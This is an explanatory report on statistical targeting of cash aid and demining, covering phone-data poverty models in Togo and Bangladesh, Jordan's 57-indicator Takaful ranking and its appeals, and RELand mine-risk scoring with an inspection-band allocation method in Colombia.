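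The formula becomes less accurate over time for two reasons. The recorded facts about a household go out of date when, for example, a child is born or the family sells its motorbike. The weights in the formula also go out of date, as when cheap radios become common and owning one no longer indicates much. Old household data did roughly three times as much damage as old weights. A new round of household visits to update that data costs about $31 million in the median country, compared with $1.3 million for the sample survey needed to recalculate the weights.

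Most programmes wait five to eight years between updates. Aiken and colleagues recommend updating both parts every one to three years in most of the real programmes they examined. They recommend an update every one or two years if a programme pays out more than about $250 a year for each household on its register, adjusted for local prices. If it pays less than $80, an update every six to ten years is enough, because more frequent surveys would cost more than the misdirected money.

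In Togo, the scores got worse even when the economists combined the old model with current phone records, which operators collect every day. An agency would therefore still have to pay for a new survey to retrain the model before each major round of grants.

### Phones against surveys and neighbours

Novissi was one programme in an unusual year, so later tests elsewhere are important. *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues, 2022) tested whether phone records could identify the ultra-poor households that qualified for an anti-poverty programme in Afghanistan. Phone records did this nearly as well as survey measures of consumption and wealth, and combining phone and survey data worked better than using either alone. However, consumption also predicted eligibility imperfectly, so the result shows that phone records can compete with other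 imperfect measures, not that they measure poverty well.

The test in Bangladesh was harder and the results were worse. In 2023 GiveDirectly and the government gave about $300 each to 22,000 households in Cox's Bazar, a southern district that hosts many Rohingya refugees. Aiken and colleagues surveyed the consumption of 5,006 households there to compare three ways of finding the poorest 21%. The first was a phone model, this time trained directly on consumption, and the second was a proxy means test with 45 traits. For the third, groups of 12 to 25 residents met in each neighbourhood and ranked its households.

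| Method | Exclusion error | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy means test | 48% | 0.82 |
| Phone model | 68% | 0.61 |
| Community ranking | 74% | 0.58 |
| Lottery | 79% | 0.50 |

The phone model reached 11 more of every 100 poor households than a lottery, and 20 fewer than the proxy means test. If the proxy means test lost accuracy at the rate given in *Moving targets*, it would take almost 12 years to become only as accurate as a new phone model. Combining both kinds of data in one model generally didn't improve on the best single source, though it did in Afghanistan.

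The result was weak partly because Cox's Bazar is small and its people have fairly similar living standards, which makes them harder to rank. The researchers also placed households without phones last, though these made up only 4% of the sample and were no poorer than the others.

The community rankings may be better than the 74% suggests, because residents may have had a different view of who needs help. They were more likely than the phone model or the proxy means test to choose widows and widowers, perhaps because they knew about troubles that a consumption survey doesn't record. The public meetings may also have failed to capture some of what people knew, since private ratings by neighbours matched consumption better than the meetings did.

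The main argument for phone records is their low cost. Home interviews for the proxy means test cost about $1.25 per household in Bangladesh, while scoring one more phone costs almost nothing. Both methods need the same consumption survey for training. With $5 million and 100,000 households to screen, the phone model would leave $236 for each recipient and the proxy means test $229. That 3% difference does not make up for the phone model reaching so many fewer poor families.

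The researchers weighed cost against accuracy with a formula in which an extra dollar is worth eight times as much to someone who consumes half as much. By this measure, the proxy means test in Bangladesh achieved 58.5% of the benefit of perfect selection at no cost, and the phone model achieved 45.1%. In Togo, with a similar budget and twice as many households to screen, the phone model did slightly better than the proxy means test, achieving 68.1% compared with 65.7%. Paying the poorest cantons first achieved 61.8%. The Togo figures cover only households whose phone numbers matched the operators' records, which favours the phone model.

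Phone records are therefore most useful when an agency has little money and many people to screen. When interviews cost $4 per household, a more typical price, the phone model was the better choice for budgets below $15 per household screened in Bangladesh and below $51 in Togo. The researchers estimate that phone targeting would be the best method for up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes.

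### Long-term poverty and sudden hunger

Novissi began as emergency relief, but its phone model was designed to identify people who were poor in general. The difference matters after a flood or a failed harvest. *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) used the same methods in Afghanistan, Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi and Togo to test what phone records can predict.

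| What the model predicted | Correlation with survey answers, lowest to highest country |
|---|---|
| Household assets | 0.20 to 0.59 |
| Consumption | 0.09 to 0.54 |
| Mental health | 0.01 to 0.23 |
| Food security | 0.04 to 0.17 |
| Income | −0.01 to 0.03 |

In the best country, phone records accounted for about 35% of the variation in assets but only 3% of the variation in food security (the squared correlations). Ranking people by their phone records would therefore direct food aid to the hungry barely better than a lottery would.

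The models also did worse within narrower groups. In Togo and Côte d'Ivoire, the correlation for assets was between 0.44 and 0.60 nationally and between 0.32 and 0.37 among rural people alone. Relief agencies usually choose among people who live in the same stricken area, so the national figures are too optimistic for them. Aiken and colleagues found in 2022 that phone records performed better relative to other methods in rural Togo than nationally, but this was because the other methods' accuracy fell even more.

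Most poverty models handle sudden losses poorly. Researchers writing on the World Bank's data blog explain that a family's welfare can collapse while its house, assets and size stay almost the same. A model that relies on those traits will predict no change, and a more complex algorithm will make the same mistake because its data has not changed.

Phone use might respond faster if, for example, a family that has lost its income buys less credit. The 2022 Togo study suggests training a model to find the people whose consumption has fallen most. This would require surveys of the same people before and after a shock, and the four-country study had only one round of interviews in each country. Until someone shows that such a model works, agencies shouldn't use a phone-based wealth score to decide which flooded families need food. They could still send money by phone, which is fast, and divide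 it equally among people in the affected area.

Phone records could also help identify who lives in that area, but the results are sometimes wrong here too. Of the people whom the records placed in Togo's eligible cantons, only 68% said they lived in one, although some respondents were unsure of their canton's name. For prefectures, which are larger than cantons, the location inferred from phone records matched people's own answers in 70% of cases, compared with 90% for the voter roll.

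## Jordan: families ranked by 57 indicators

Togo used phone records because it had no register of poor households. Jordan, a country of about 11 million people, has a register that draws on the records of more than 40 public institutions. The government uses it to rank families for monthly cash under the Unified Cash Transfer Program, still widely known by its original name, Takaful (roughly "solidarity" in Arabic).

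Jordan ended its bread subsidy in 2018 and wanted to protect low-income families from the higher prices (Hickey and Steyn, 2024, *Unified Cash Transfer Program*). The following year, the country launched Takaful with help from World Bank loans. A family gets 40 dinars ($56) a month for its first member and 15 for each additional one, up to 100 dinars. Families with an elderly or disabled member, among others, can get another 36. In the first half of 2022, more than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places.

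### From application to payment

The National Aid Fund (NAF), the government agency that runs the programme, selects families in five steps.

1. The head of the household fills in a form online or at a registration centre. About 80% of the data come from the national register, which covers formal jobs, pensions, vehicles and businesses. The family adds its informal income, its living expenses and its electricity and water meter numbers.
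2. NAF applies the basic rules. The head must be a Jordanian citizen who doesn't work for the public sector or the military, and the household must be below the official poverty line. A car less than five years old, or a business worth at least 3,000 dinars, disqualifies the family.
3. A proxy means test uses 57 weighted indicators to estimate the household's income.
4. NAF ranks the households and pays the poorest first, until it has filled all the places.
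5. Staff visit homes or inspect them by video call. If they find an error, they correct the register and the software ranks the family again.

Janz and Nimeh (2025), in *Harnessing Administrative Data for Impact*, give the formula behind the ranking:

income per person = (the higher of estimated and reported income) ÷ household size

NAF set the cut-off at 119.2 dinars per person a month, based on what the programme could afford. Using the higher of reported and estimated income guards against applicants who hide income, but it also means that a family can't correct an estimate that is too high by reporting its true income. If a family of five accurately reports an income of 500 dinars a month but the formula estimates 650, its figure is 130 dinars per person and it gets nothing.

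Payment nearly always follows the score. Janz and Nimeh found that only about 2.5% of households ranked as eligible went unpaid, and about 1.3% of those ranked as ineligible were paid.

In 2023 NAF disclosed whether some indicators raise or lower a family's chances of getting aid. A female head of household, a chronic illness, more children or living in a tent raises them, while an older car, livestock or high electricity use lowers them. NAF would not release the full list or the weights, which it said were for internal use and "constantly changing". Its technical description mentioned ten layers of poor households with 100 sub-layers each. Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute thought it sounded like a bizarre account of a neural network.

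Janz and Nimeh give a much plainer account, in which NAF, the World Bank and Jordan's statistics department built an ordinary proxy means test from a 2017–18 household survey. The paper's appendix contains the full model and eleven filters that automatically exclude a household. Researchers can therefore examine the method, although the weights may have changed since. But a rejected family needs to know its own score, the data behind it and the current cut-off.

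### What 70 interviews found

The main investigation of the programme is Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023). Between October 2021 and April 2023 the organisation conducted 70 interviews, including 36 with people or families who had applied for Takaful and nine with people who had applied for support but did not say which kind. The other interviewees included shop owners, charity workers, officials and staff of stationery shops that charge a fee to help people apply. It also analysed 395 posts and comments from two Facebook groups.

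Five people believed that a car had counted against them. Mariam, who lives in al-Burbaita, one of Jordan's poorest villages, said her family used its car to fetch water and sometimes couldn't afford the diesel. A local activist had six or seven of his neighbours' cars registered in his name so that the cars wouldn't count against them when they applied. NAF replied that about 25% of recipients own cars. This shows that an old car doesn't rule a family out, but not that the weight given to cars is fair. A car may be a good sign of income in Amman, the capital, but a poor one in a village where people have to drive to get water.

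NAF treats high electricity and water use as a sign of higher income. Human Rights Watch points out that poor families may use more electricity because they have badly insulated homes and old appliances. Nearly everyone the researchers asked about electricity used 500 to 600 kilowatt-hours a month, compared with a median of 300. NAF could still be right about the average family, but a formula fitted to averages will misjudge families who aren't typical.

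Applicants reported their own income and expenses through an online form, which they said rejected expenses higher than their income. Ten admitted to inflating their income or understating their expenses to get past the error message. NAF said it accepted expenses up to about 20% above income, and had introduced the limit because many people were declaring high expenses and no income.

The false figures may have hurt applicants less than they feared. One man with a wife and four children declared 300 dinars of income that he didn't earn. Under the formula in Janz and Nimeh, that is 50 dinars per person, far below the cut-off, so the false income alone could not have disqualified him.

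The citizenship rule could do much more harm. Jordanian women generally can't pass their nationality to a foreign husband or their children, and NAF counts only the Jordanians in a household. Even without a survey, it is clear that this undercounts the people such a family has to feed. Fatima, who was married to an Egyptian and has four children, reported a family income of 300 dinars, or 50 dinars for each of six people. If NAF counted all the income but only one person, her figure would be 300, more than twice the cut-off. She applied three more times after the emergency version of the programme ended, and NAF rejected her each time.

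Interviews can reveal mechanisms like this, but they can't show how often families are wrongly excluded. The people interviewed were not a random sample, and rejected applicants usually had to guess why they were rejected. The shortage of places also makes a rejection hard to interpret. About 580,000 households were below the poverty line in 2022, according to Human Rights Watch's *Jordan Should Take Social Protection All the Way* (2023). With 120,000 places, even a perfect ranking would have left out 79% of them, though some received other aid. To measure the formula's own errors, researchers would have to record what a random sample of applicants consume and compare it with NAF's decisions. Human Rights Watch urged NAF to publish its error rates.

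### The replies, and changes up to 2026

The World Bank told Human Rights Watch that Takaful was "amongst the most redistributive and cost-effective poverty reduction programs currently active in Jordan". It also said that technology was no substitute for contact between institutions and people. The Bank was helping NAF refine the formula and expected to release an evaluation in July 2023. NAF stressed that no single indicator excluded anyone, apart from the limits on new cars and larger businesses. It pointed to an Islamic charity fund for families without a national ID, but that fund reaches few people and usually pays little.

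Some independent evidence suggests that the money helps. Janz and Nimeh studied the programme's first two years under its new name and found better school enrolment and more employment among heads of household, mostly in irregular work, but little increase in incomes or assets. These results cover the cash's effects on recipients, so they can't show whether NAF chose the right families.

The programme has grown since the investigation. The Jordan Times reported that the government added 15,000 households in 2024 and another 15,000 in 2025, when the unified programme supported 198,868. In September 2026 NAF's director, Khitam Shnikat, said that the fund's budget was comfortable and could meet every request (Saraya News, *من 40 إلى 136 دينارا .. المعونة الوطنية توضح قيمة الدعم النقدي للأسر*). In November she told members of parliament that NAF still used 57 indicators, updated its data from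 the register every month and had a waiting list of no more than 2,000 families (Khaberni, *250 ألف أسرة أردنية تتلقى معونات شهرية من صندوق المعونة الوطنية*).

The short waiting list is weak evidence that few poor families miss out, because families the formula rejected are presumably not on it. But the monthly updates are a strength, because old household data did more damage than old weights in the six-country study of ageing formulas.

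In 2024 the government approved a plan to use the register for five more services, including health insurance and energy support, according to the World Bank's *Jordan's National Aid Fund Cash Transfer Program* (2024). A family could then lose both its cash aid and its health insurance because of an outdated vehicle record.

### Why small differences in score mean little

Studies from other countries help show how far to trust such a ranking. Yamin (2026), in *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information*, puts the average errors of the basic formula that Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle tested in nine African countries at about 37% for inclusion and 72% for exclusion. At those rates, the number of households the formula classified as poor was less than half the number that were actually poor. Jordan avoids this shortfall by paying families in ranked order until the places run out, but its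 selection still depends on the order of the list.

Yamin also compared prediction methods using surveys from nine African countries, in work first released in 2025. Depending on the country, linear regression explained 12% to 50% of the variation in consumption, and XGBoost, a flexible machine-learning method, explained 14% to 50%.

The table shows what this means for two families with different predicted incomes per person. It assumes that log consumption has a standard deviation of 0.7 and that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve.

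| Predicted incomes, in dinars | Chance that the lower-ranked income is really lower, if the model explains 50% | The same chance if it explains 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 115 and 124 | 54% | 53% |
| 100 and 150 | 72% | 67% |
| 75 and 225 | 94% | 88% |

Choosing between families at 115 and 124 dinars, on either side of Jordan's cut-off, is therefore little better than tossing a coin. Jordan's formula may be more accurate than these examples, but a gap this small would mean little under any realistic model.

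Payment makes the arbitrary line more harmful. If both families have five members, the one at 115 dinars gets 100 dinars a month, or 20 per person, which raises it to 135 per person. The other stays at 124, so the programme would have reversed their order even if both predictions were exactly right.

A better model could still help. *Enhancing Poverty Targeting with Spatial Machine Learning* (2025) reports that models using information about clusters of poverty in Indonesia reduced exclusion errors to between 20% and 24%. These rates aren't directly comparable with the African figure of 72%, because exclusion error also depends on how many households a programme pays. *Predicting Poverty* (2025) recommends random forests or simple logit models, which predict whether a household is poor, over ordinary regression.

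Changing how a programme uses the predictions may help more than changing the model. In simulations, Yamin compared ways of setting payments by how far each family seemed to fall below the poverty line. Treating the regression's estimates as exact achieved 14.6% of the improvement possible with perfect information, and treating XGBoost's as exact achieved 20.7%. A rule that kept the regression but adjusted each estimate for its uncertainty achieved 24.5%. This rule made fewer large payments to families whose extreme scores were partly due to error, and reached about 1.8 times as many poor people under the same budget ceiling.

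NAF has already removed one source of this problem. Until 2021, a family's rank determined both whether it was paid and how much, but NAF stopped using rank to set the size of payments after complaints that this was arbitrary and confusing.

### Targeted or universal payments

Human Rights Watch wants Jordan to stop ranking families and move to universal benefits. In this debate, "universal" usually means paying everyone in a broad category, such as all children or everyone over a certain age, regardless of income.

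The best argument for targeting is that it gives poor people more of a fixed budget. Suppose there are 1,000 households, 240 of them poor, and 10,000 dinars to spend each month.

| Who gets the money | Payment | Poor households paid | Total for poor households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10 dinars | 240 | 2,400 dinars |
| 100 households, half of them poor | 100 dinars | 50 | 5,000 dinars |
| 100 households, all of them poor | 100 dinars | 100 | 10,000 dinars |

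Even when half the grants go to the wrong families, ranking delivers twice as much to the poor as equal payments do. Ten dinars also makes little difference to a family that can't pay its rent, whereas 100 might. The World Bank says it supports universal social protection as a goal, but regards targeting as one of the most cost-effective ways for a government with little money to fill gaps in the meantime.

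The best argument for universal benefits starts with the 190 poor households in the second row that get nothing. Their scores rank them as less poor than their neighbours, often on weak evidence, and they may have no practical way to prove the ranking wrong. To claim a child benefit, a family needs little more than a birth certificate. The state doesn't have to monitor people's cars and electricity use, and nobody has to give up a useful car to qualify. A basic income also did about as well as more elaborate formulas in Brown and colleagues' simulations.

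Supporters of universal benefits also deny that the budget is fixed. The International Labour Organization argues that governments can raise new revenue or move existing funds, and that the spending can return more than it costs by stimulating the economy. The consultancy Development Pathways estimated that modest child, disability and old-age benefits in Jordan would cost 280 million dinars (less than 1% of GDP) in the first year and slightly more than 2% of GDP by 2035. NAF's 2026 budget for social assistance is also 280 million dinars, according to Saraya News. Jordan could therefore fund the first year of these benefits by taking roughly all the money from current recipients, or keep both programs and spend about twice as much.

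If the budget can't grow, taking money from current recipients to fund wider benefits would be hard to defend, because many of them are poor and would lose most of their payment. If wider benefits would persuade voters to fund a larger budget, poor families could end up with more even though most of the money goes to others. The interviews can't show whether the budget would grow. Universal benefits also wouldn't fix every fault found in the interviews, since a child benefit for citizens only would still exclude Fatima's children. Whichever system it prefers, Jordan could now change how it counts household members.

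### What a useful appeal needs

Any scheme that ranks families will make mistakes, so the families it rejects need a way to appeal. For an appeal to be useful, the family needs a specific reason for the refusal, a chance to correct the data used, a deadline for an answer, and a reviewer who can change the outcome.

In 2022, NAF told rejected Takaful applicants by text message or online that they were "not among the poorest", which gave them nothing to dispute. Fatima appealed online, and NAF upheld its decision without explanation. Khaberni reports that by November 2026 applicants could follow their cases online and object to any item in their application. That is a clear improvement if the system shows them the items that affected their score. A useful notice would state, for example, that the register lists a 2019 pickup, that the formula estimates the family's income at 126 dinars per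 person, and that the cut-off is 119.2.

Staff can correct some inputs. If the register still lists a car that the family has sold, staff can remove it and the software can calculate a new score. But the wrong record often belongs to another agency. One man in al-Burbaita said that government records still showed him as the owner of a car he had transferred 15 days earlier. NAF should be able to accept a sale document and correct its own copy before the vehicle agency updates its record.

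Deadlines have to apply to NAF as well as to applicants. One employee told Atef, who lives in Zarqa, that he had been rejected because the home visitor couldn't find his house, and another told him it was "too late" to appeal. A local supervisor faxed an appeal for him anyway, but he never heard back. Others asked on Facebook how long they would have to wait for an answer.

NAF received about 100,000 appeals between January and October 2022. If all 107 employees assigned to Takaful had worked only on appeals, each would have had about 934 to handle. The call centre now has 14 staff and gets about 2,000 calls a day at its busiest. If all 14 answered calls for eight hours, they would have less than three and a half minutes for each one. Ammon News reports in *World Bank disburses $111mln to Jordan's Social Protection Program* that a new social registry, due at the end of 2025, has been delayed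 to June 2026. The World Bank's assessment mentions arrangements for complaints during the transition, according to Alwakeel News' *البنك الدولي يصرف 111 مليون دولار لدعم برنامج الحماية الاجتماعية في الأردن*.

NAF claimed a 98% response rate in 2022 and said in its annual report for 2025 that it had dealt with every complaint. But a reply that repeats the original decision also counts as a response. The number of appeals that led to a payment would be much more informative.

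Staff can clearly correct a family's data, and a correction can change the family's rank. It is less clear whether anyone can approve a family whose data are right but whose score is wrong. Home visits could show that a score is wrong, but they seem to be used mainly to check families who might otherwise be paid. Shnikat said visits confirm the entitlement of only about a third of the families visited. Visitors can also be prejudiced. One couple said an interviewer on a video call asked them to show "something messy" as proof of their need.

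NAF could allow overrides by letting a named reviewer approve a family based on a home visit and a short record of its spending and debts. It would also have to reserve some places for successful appeals, because otherwise the reviewer could agree that a family is poor and still have no money to give it.

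## Colombia: checking uncertain cases before clearing landmines

Jordan's aid fund could use home visits to find out which families its formula gets wrong, but it has too few staff to visit everyone, so someone has to choose which cases to check. Researchers have worked out a way to make this choice using data from landmine clearance in Colombia, where teams can check whether a place is mined before others spend months clearing it.

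Colombia had recorded 12,658 victims of mines and unexploded ordnance by the end of 2025, according to the UN Mine Action Service page *Colombia 2*. Mine Action Review's *Colombia Clearing the Mines 2025* calls a nationwide survey unfeasible, so teams need a way to choose where to look. They work in three stages. Survey staff first study records and interview residents to mark suspected areas. Other teams then use detectors or dogs to confirm those areas or rule them out, and deminers clear the confirmed ones. Risk models help with the first stage.

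### RELand and its field test

The main model for Colombia is RELand, which Dulce Rubio, Zeng and colleagues (2023) built with the UN Mine Action Service and a Colombian demining charity. It divides the land into 500-metre squares and scores each one for the risk of mines, using 70 facts such as the square's distance from past mine incidents, coca fields, rivers and roads. Livestock land is a useful sign that a square is free of mines, because grazing animals would set them off. The training data come from 15 municipalities in the department of Antioquia where deminers had finished their work, so the developers knew which squares had contained mines (1.6% of the total).

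Most mines turn up near earlier incidents. A model can look accurate by learning only that pattern, and then miss every mine far from a recorded incident. The developers therefore separated the map squares where the pattern holds from those where it doesn't, and penalised the model in training if it did well on only one group.

The researchers tested RELand on each of 15 municipalities after training it on the other 14. Its average AUC, the ranking measure used in Togo, was 0.93, compared with 0.86 for a model that used only the distance to the nearest past incident. On average, RELand ranked 132 clean squares above a mined one, while the simpler model ranked 227. That is a 42% reduction, though *Identification of hazardous areas for priority landmine clearance* (Dulce Rubio, 2024) describes it as halving both false alarms and clearance time. The study did not measure clearance time. The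 simpler model is also a poor substitute for human surveyors, who talk to residents as well as looking at past incidents.

The field evidence is thin. By October 2024, a humanitarian organisation had been testing RELand in two municipalities for more than a year, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Each year landmines kill residents of war torn countries*. Residents of one municipality asked the teams to start with two areas that the model had also flagged. This match is encouraging, but it also means that people there already knew where to look. By November 2024, teams had found three mines in one priority area, and Dulce Rubio expected full results within six months, but these don't seem to have appeared. Finding three mines is valuable, but judging the model would require knowing how many flagged areas had no mines and what surveyors would have found without it.

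Cirillo, Solmaz and colleagues (2024) report accuracy of up to 92% for Desk-AId, a separate system covering Afghanistan, but on data they had balanced between hazardous and other points. If 1.6% of real squares were mined, as in Antioquia, and the model correctly classified 92% of both mined and clean squares, only about 16% of the squares it flagged would contain mines. The researchers also had no confirmed clean areas to train the model on, so they assumed that points close to known minefields were clean, reasoning that experts had probably surveyed them.

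Colombia's incident records contain errors too. Mine Action Review's *Colombia Clearing the Mines 2024* (2024) urges the country to clean them up, and Landmine Monitor's *Mine Action* gives the example of a hand grenade confiscated by soldiers but logged as a mine. The war is also still shifting from place to place. UNMAS's *Colombia* lists 46 municipalities that reported no explosive incidents between January 2021 and June 2025 but have reported some since.

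### Why a perfect score still sends teams to clean land

Better records would improve the scores, but only up to a point. If ten sites look identical in the data and seven contain mines, the correct score for each is 0.7. A team that clears all ten clears three of them unnecessarily, and nothing in the data shows which three.

This is the same irreducible uncertainty, which statisticians call aleatoric, that limits poverty formulas. "Irreducible" is slightly misleading, since it means only that no algorithm can do better with the same data. Someone who walks the site with a detector gets new data and may settle the question.

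### Which sites to inspect

In *The Limits of AI-Driven Allocation*, Cortes-Gomez, Patiño and colleagues (2026) ask how to use a limited number of inspections when the scores are already correct. Their answer is to clear the highest-scoring sites without inspection and inspect the band just below them, which includes the old cut-off. Teams then clear the sites in the band that prove to be mined and leave everything below the band. They would clear the highest-scoring sites even after inspecting them, since nearly all turn out to be mined, and inspections of the lowest-scoring sites seldom find mines.

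Two budget equations fix the band. Let α be the share of all sites that teams can inspect and β the share they can clear, and let F(s) be the share of sites with a score of s or less. The band runs from a score of "low" to a score of "high":

F(high) − F(low) = α

∫ s dF(s) from low to high + 1 − F(high) = β

Under the first equation, inspecting every site in the band uses up the available inspections. The integral in the second equation adds up the scores in the band, which gives the expected share of sites that inspectors will find to be mined. Clearing those sites and every site above the band uses up the clearance budget. When an inspection finds no mines, a clearance is freed for another site.

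The proof has three steps, and each compares a plan with a slightly different one.

1. No site that teams clear without inspection should score lower than one they inspect. If they inspect a site at 0.8 and clear one at 0.6 unseen, they clear 1.4 mined sites on average and use 1.8 clearances. Swapping the two still clears 1.4 mined sites but uses only 1.6 clearances, so there is something left over for another site.
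2. Once the inspections are settled, each remaining clearance finds mines with a probability equal to the site's score. It should therefore go to the highest-scoring site that nobody has inspected. Together with the first step, this puts all the direct clearances above all the inspections.
3. There should be no gap between the two groups. Moving an inspection from a site at 0.5 to one at 0.6 finds 0.1 more mined sites on average. Clearing them takes 0.1 of a clearance away from the lowest-scoring site on the direct list. If that site scores 0.8, the plan loses 0.08 and gains 0.1. The gain is always larger because no site on the margin is certain to be mined, so the band moves up until it meets the direct list.

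In an example with 1,000 sites, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the budget covers 300 clearances and 100 inspections. Without inspections, teams clear every site scoring above 0.7. The average score of those sites is 0.85, so about 255 of the 300 are mined. With inspections, the equations become high − low = 0.1 and (high² − low²) ÷ 2 + 1 − high = 0.3, so teams inspect sites scoring between about 0.67 and 0.77.

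| Score | Sites | What teams do | Clearances used | Mined sites cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.77 | 228 | Clear without inspection | 228 | 202 |
| 0.67 to 0.77 | 100 | Inspect, then clear if mined | 72 | 72 |
| Below 0.67 | 672 | Nothing | 0 | 0 |

The total rises from about 255 to about 274 with the same 300 clearances. Inspecting the 100 highest-scoring sites would raise it to only about 258, and inspecting the 100 lowest-scoring sites to about 256.

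### Simulated results for mines and incomes

How much inspections help depends on how the scores are spread. Cortes-Gomez and colleagues simulated populations in which half the sites need help. They allowed enough clearances for 35% of sites, and either no inspections or an equal number.

| How the scores are spread | Clearances that reach a site in need, without inspections | With inspections |
|---|---|---|
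| Nearly all close to 0 or 1 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| Evenly from 0 to 1 | 82% | 99% |
| Bunched around 0.5 | 62% | 85% |
| All exactly 0.5 | 50% | 75% |

In the last row the scores are useless, but inspections still help. Inspecting 350 of the 1,000 sites finds 175 that need clearing. The other 175 clearances go to sites chosen at random, about half of which need clearing.

They then used real data from Granada, a municipality in Antioquia with 773 squares, about 10% of them mined. The budget covered clearing 10% of the squares and inspecting another 10%. With their best model, the share of clearances that reached mined squares rose from 37% or 39% (they give both figures) to 70%. Simpler rules did less well, with 57% for inspecting the squares just below the old cut-off and 63% for centring the inspection band on it. In the evenly spread example, centring the band would have done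 almost as well as the best choice, so the distribution of scores near the cut-off matters. This was a simulation using the results of finished operations, and no team in the field has tried the method.

The second test used income records for about 1.6 million Americans as a stand-in for a benefit aimed at people on low incomes. There was enough money for 30% of them, and inspections raised the share of correct payments from 65% to 80%. Cortes-Gomez and colleagues describe these figures as the share of people correctly identified as low-income, but the outcome in their data is an income *above* $50,000, which about 37% of people have. If the other 63% were the target, paying people by lottery would already be right 63% of the time, yet one of the models started at 60%. The test therefore probably measured how well the method finds higher earners. The mathematics works the same way in either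 direction, but the test is weak evidence about a benefits programme.

### Dividing money between inspection and aid

So far the inspections have been free. When they come out of the same budget as clearance, inspecting a site first makes sense only if it costs less than the clearance it is likely to save. A site with score s is clean with probability 1 − s, so a team should inspect first if

cost of inspection < (1 − s) × cost of clearance

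which gives the rule in Cortes-Gomez and colleagues:

score above which to clear without inspection = 1 − (cost of inspection ÷ cost of clearance)

If an inspection costs a fifth as much as a clearance, teams should clear every site above 0.8 directly and spend what is left on inspecting the others, starting with those closest to 0.8. If they can't afford to clear every site above 0.8, they shouldn't inspect any. The table applies this to the same 1,000 sites, with $3 million to spend and clearances at $10,000 each.

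| Cost of an inspection | Cleared without inspection | Sites inspected | Mined sites cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | Scores above 0.95 | 293 | 284 |
| $1,000 | Scores above 0.90 | 225 | 272 |
| $2,000 | Scores above 0.80 | 106 | 259 |
| $3,000 or more | Scores above 0.70 | None | 255 |

The gain from inspections shrinks fast as each one takes more resources. In demining, proving that land is clean can take nearly as much work as clearing it. According to Cirillo and colleagues, a team of ten can clear at most 500 square metres a day by hand, and at that pace one of RELand's squares would take 500 days. Only a much less thorough check could take little enough work to be worthwhile, and it will miss some mines. Cash aid looks more promising, since a home interview in Bangladesh cost less than 1% of the grant, though such a short interview doesn't settle whether a family is poor.

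### When the assumptions fail

The theorem assumes that inspections never err. If inspectors in the worked example missed one mined site in five, they would wrongly declare about 14 of the band's 72 mined sites safe. Teams could use those 14 clearances on sites just below the band and would still clear about 269 mined sites in total, well above the 255 without inspections. But people would be farming 14 mined sites that inspectors had called safe, which may be worse than never having inspected them. In a benefits office, a caseworker does the inspecting, and their judgement may be no better than the score.

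It also counts every miss as equally bad, even though a mined path to a school matters more than a mined ridge that nobody crosses. An agency could multiply each score by the number of people at risk, so that a school path at 0.4 outranks a ridge at 0.9. The band would no longer be a range of scores, and someone would have to choose the weights.

Sites also differ in how much they cost to check. The band is defined by score, so its squares may be scattered across a whole province, and moving a demining team between them is expensive. RELand has a separate step that selects clusters of squares within a budget. It adds a bonus for each pair of selected squares, which grows with their scores and shrinks with the distance between them. A real plan would have to combine the two methods and would be more complicated than either.

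Incorrect scores are the most serious problem. Random errors weaken the method without ruining it, and the Granada simulation shows gains even with estimated scores. Errors do much more harm when the model is wrong in the same direction about a whole group of places. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 sites lie in a district with no recorded incidents because armed groups kept it closed for years. If the model scores each site at 0.1 but the true chance of mines is 0.7, about 140 mined sites are neither inspected nor cleared.

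The inspections wouldn't reveal this because they only cover sites with a predicted probability between 0.67 and 0.77. The model is right in that range, where about 72 in 100 sites turn out to be mined, as it predicted. Retraining on the results wouldn't help either, since none of them come from the closed district. Jordan's home visits may miss similar errors.

### Random checks among low scores

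Teams can find such a mistake only by checking some places that the model rates as safe. In the worked example, if the scores are right and teams move ten of the 100 inspections to randomly chosen sites below the band, they clear about 273 mined sites instead of 274. The loss is larger when nearly all low-scoring sites are clean, as in Colombia, but even if all ten checks found nothing, teams would clear only about two fewer mined sites.

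If the misjudged district contained 5% of the low-scoring sites, ten random checks would miss it 60% of the time. It would be better to spread the checks across municipalities and do more of them in places with recent changes or few records, such as the 46 municipalities on the UNMAS list. Ten checks inside the closed district would find about seven mined sites where the model predicted one, a gap large enough to reveal the problem without statistical analysis.

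Checks that find no mines are much harder to interpret. Thirty random checks that find nothing show only that fewer than about 10% of such sites are likely to be mined, and lowering that figure to 1% takes about 300 checks. An agency that can do only a few should use them to look for large mistakes, not to declare the low-scoring land safe.

### A better model, more clearances or a lottery

The money for inspections could be spent in other ways. In the worked example, a model that perfectly identified mined sites would get all 300 clearances right, 45 more than the ordinary scores do, but 68 extra clearances would do as much good. The 100 inspections do about as much good as 28 extra clearances.

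Perdomo, in a 2024 paper on the relative value of prediction, and Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, in a 2025 paper on identifying the worst-off, studied this trade-off in general. They used what they call the prediction-access ratio:

(gain from serving slightly more people) ÷ (gain from slightly better predictions)

When a programme can serve only a small share of the population, the ratio is very large, so expanding the programme does far more good than an equal improvement in accuracy. This fits WFP's situation in Somalia.

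These results rely on simplified models, mostly with bell-curve data, and the ratio ignores costs. A small gain in accuracy may take a few weeks of an analyst's time, whereas more food always costs more money. In *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026) therefore propose that agencies use their own data to calculate the gain from each option and compare it with the cost. If the next dollar would do the most good as aid, the agency should move money there until an extra dollar would do equal good in each option. They apply this method to cash transfers in Ethiopia and job services in Germany, and conclude that agencies cannot rely on a general rule to decide which investment matters most.

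A manager can seldom increase the aid budget but may be able to get a grant for software, which would explain much of the enthusiasm for models. But a better model can serve many municipalities for several years, while a clearance helps one place. Better algorithms also can't reduce uncertainty that the existing data can't resolve, so beyond some point improving a model means paying for new data.

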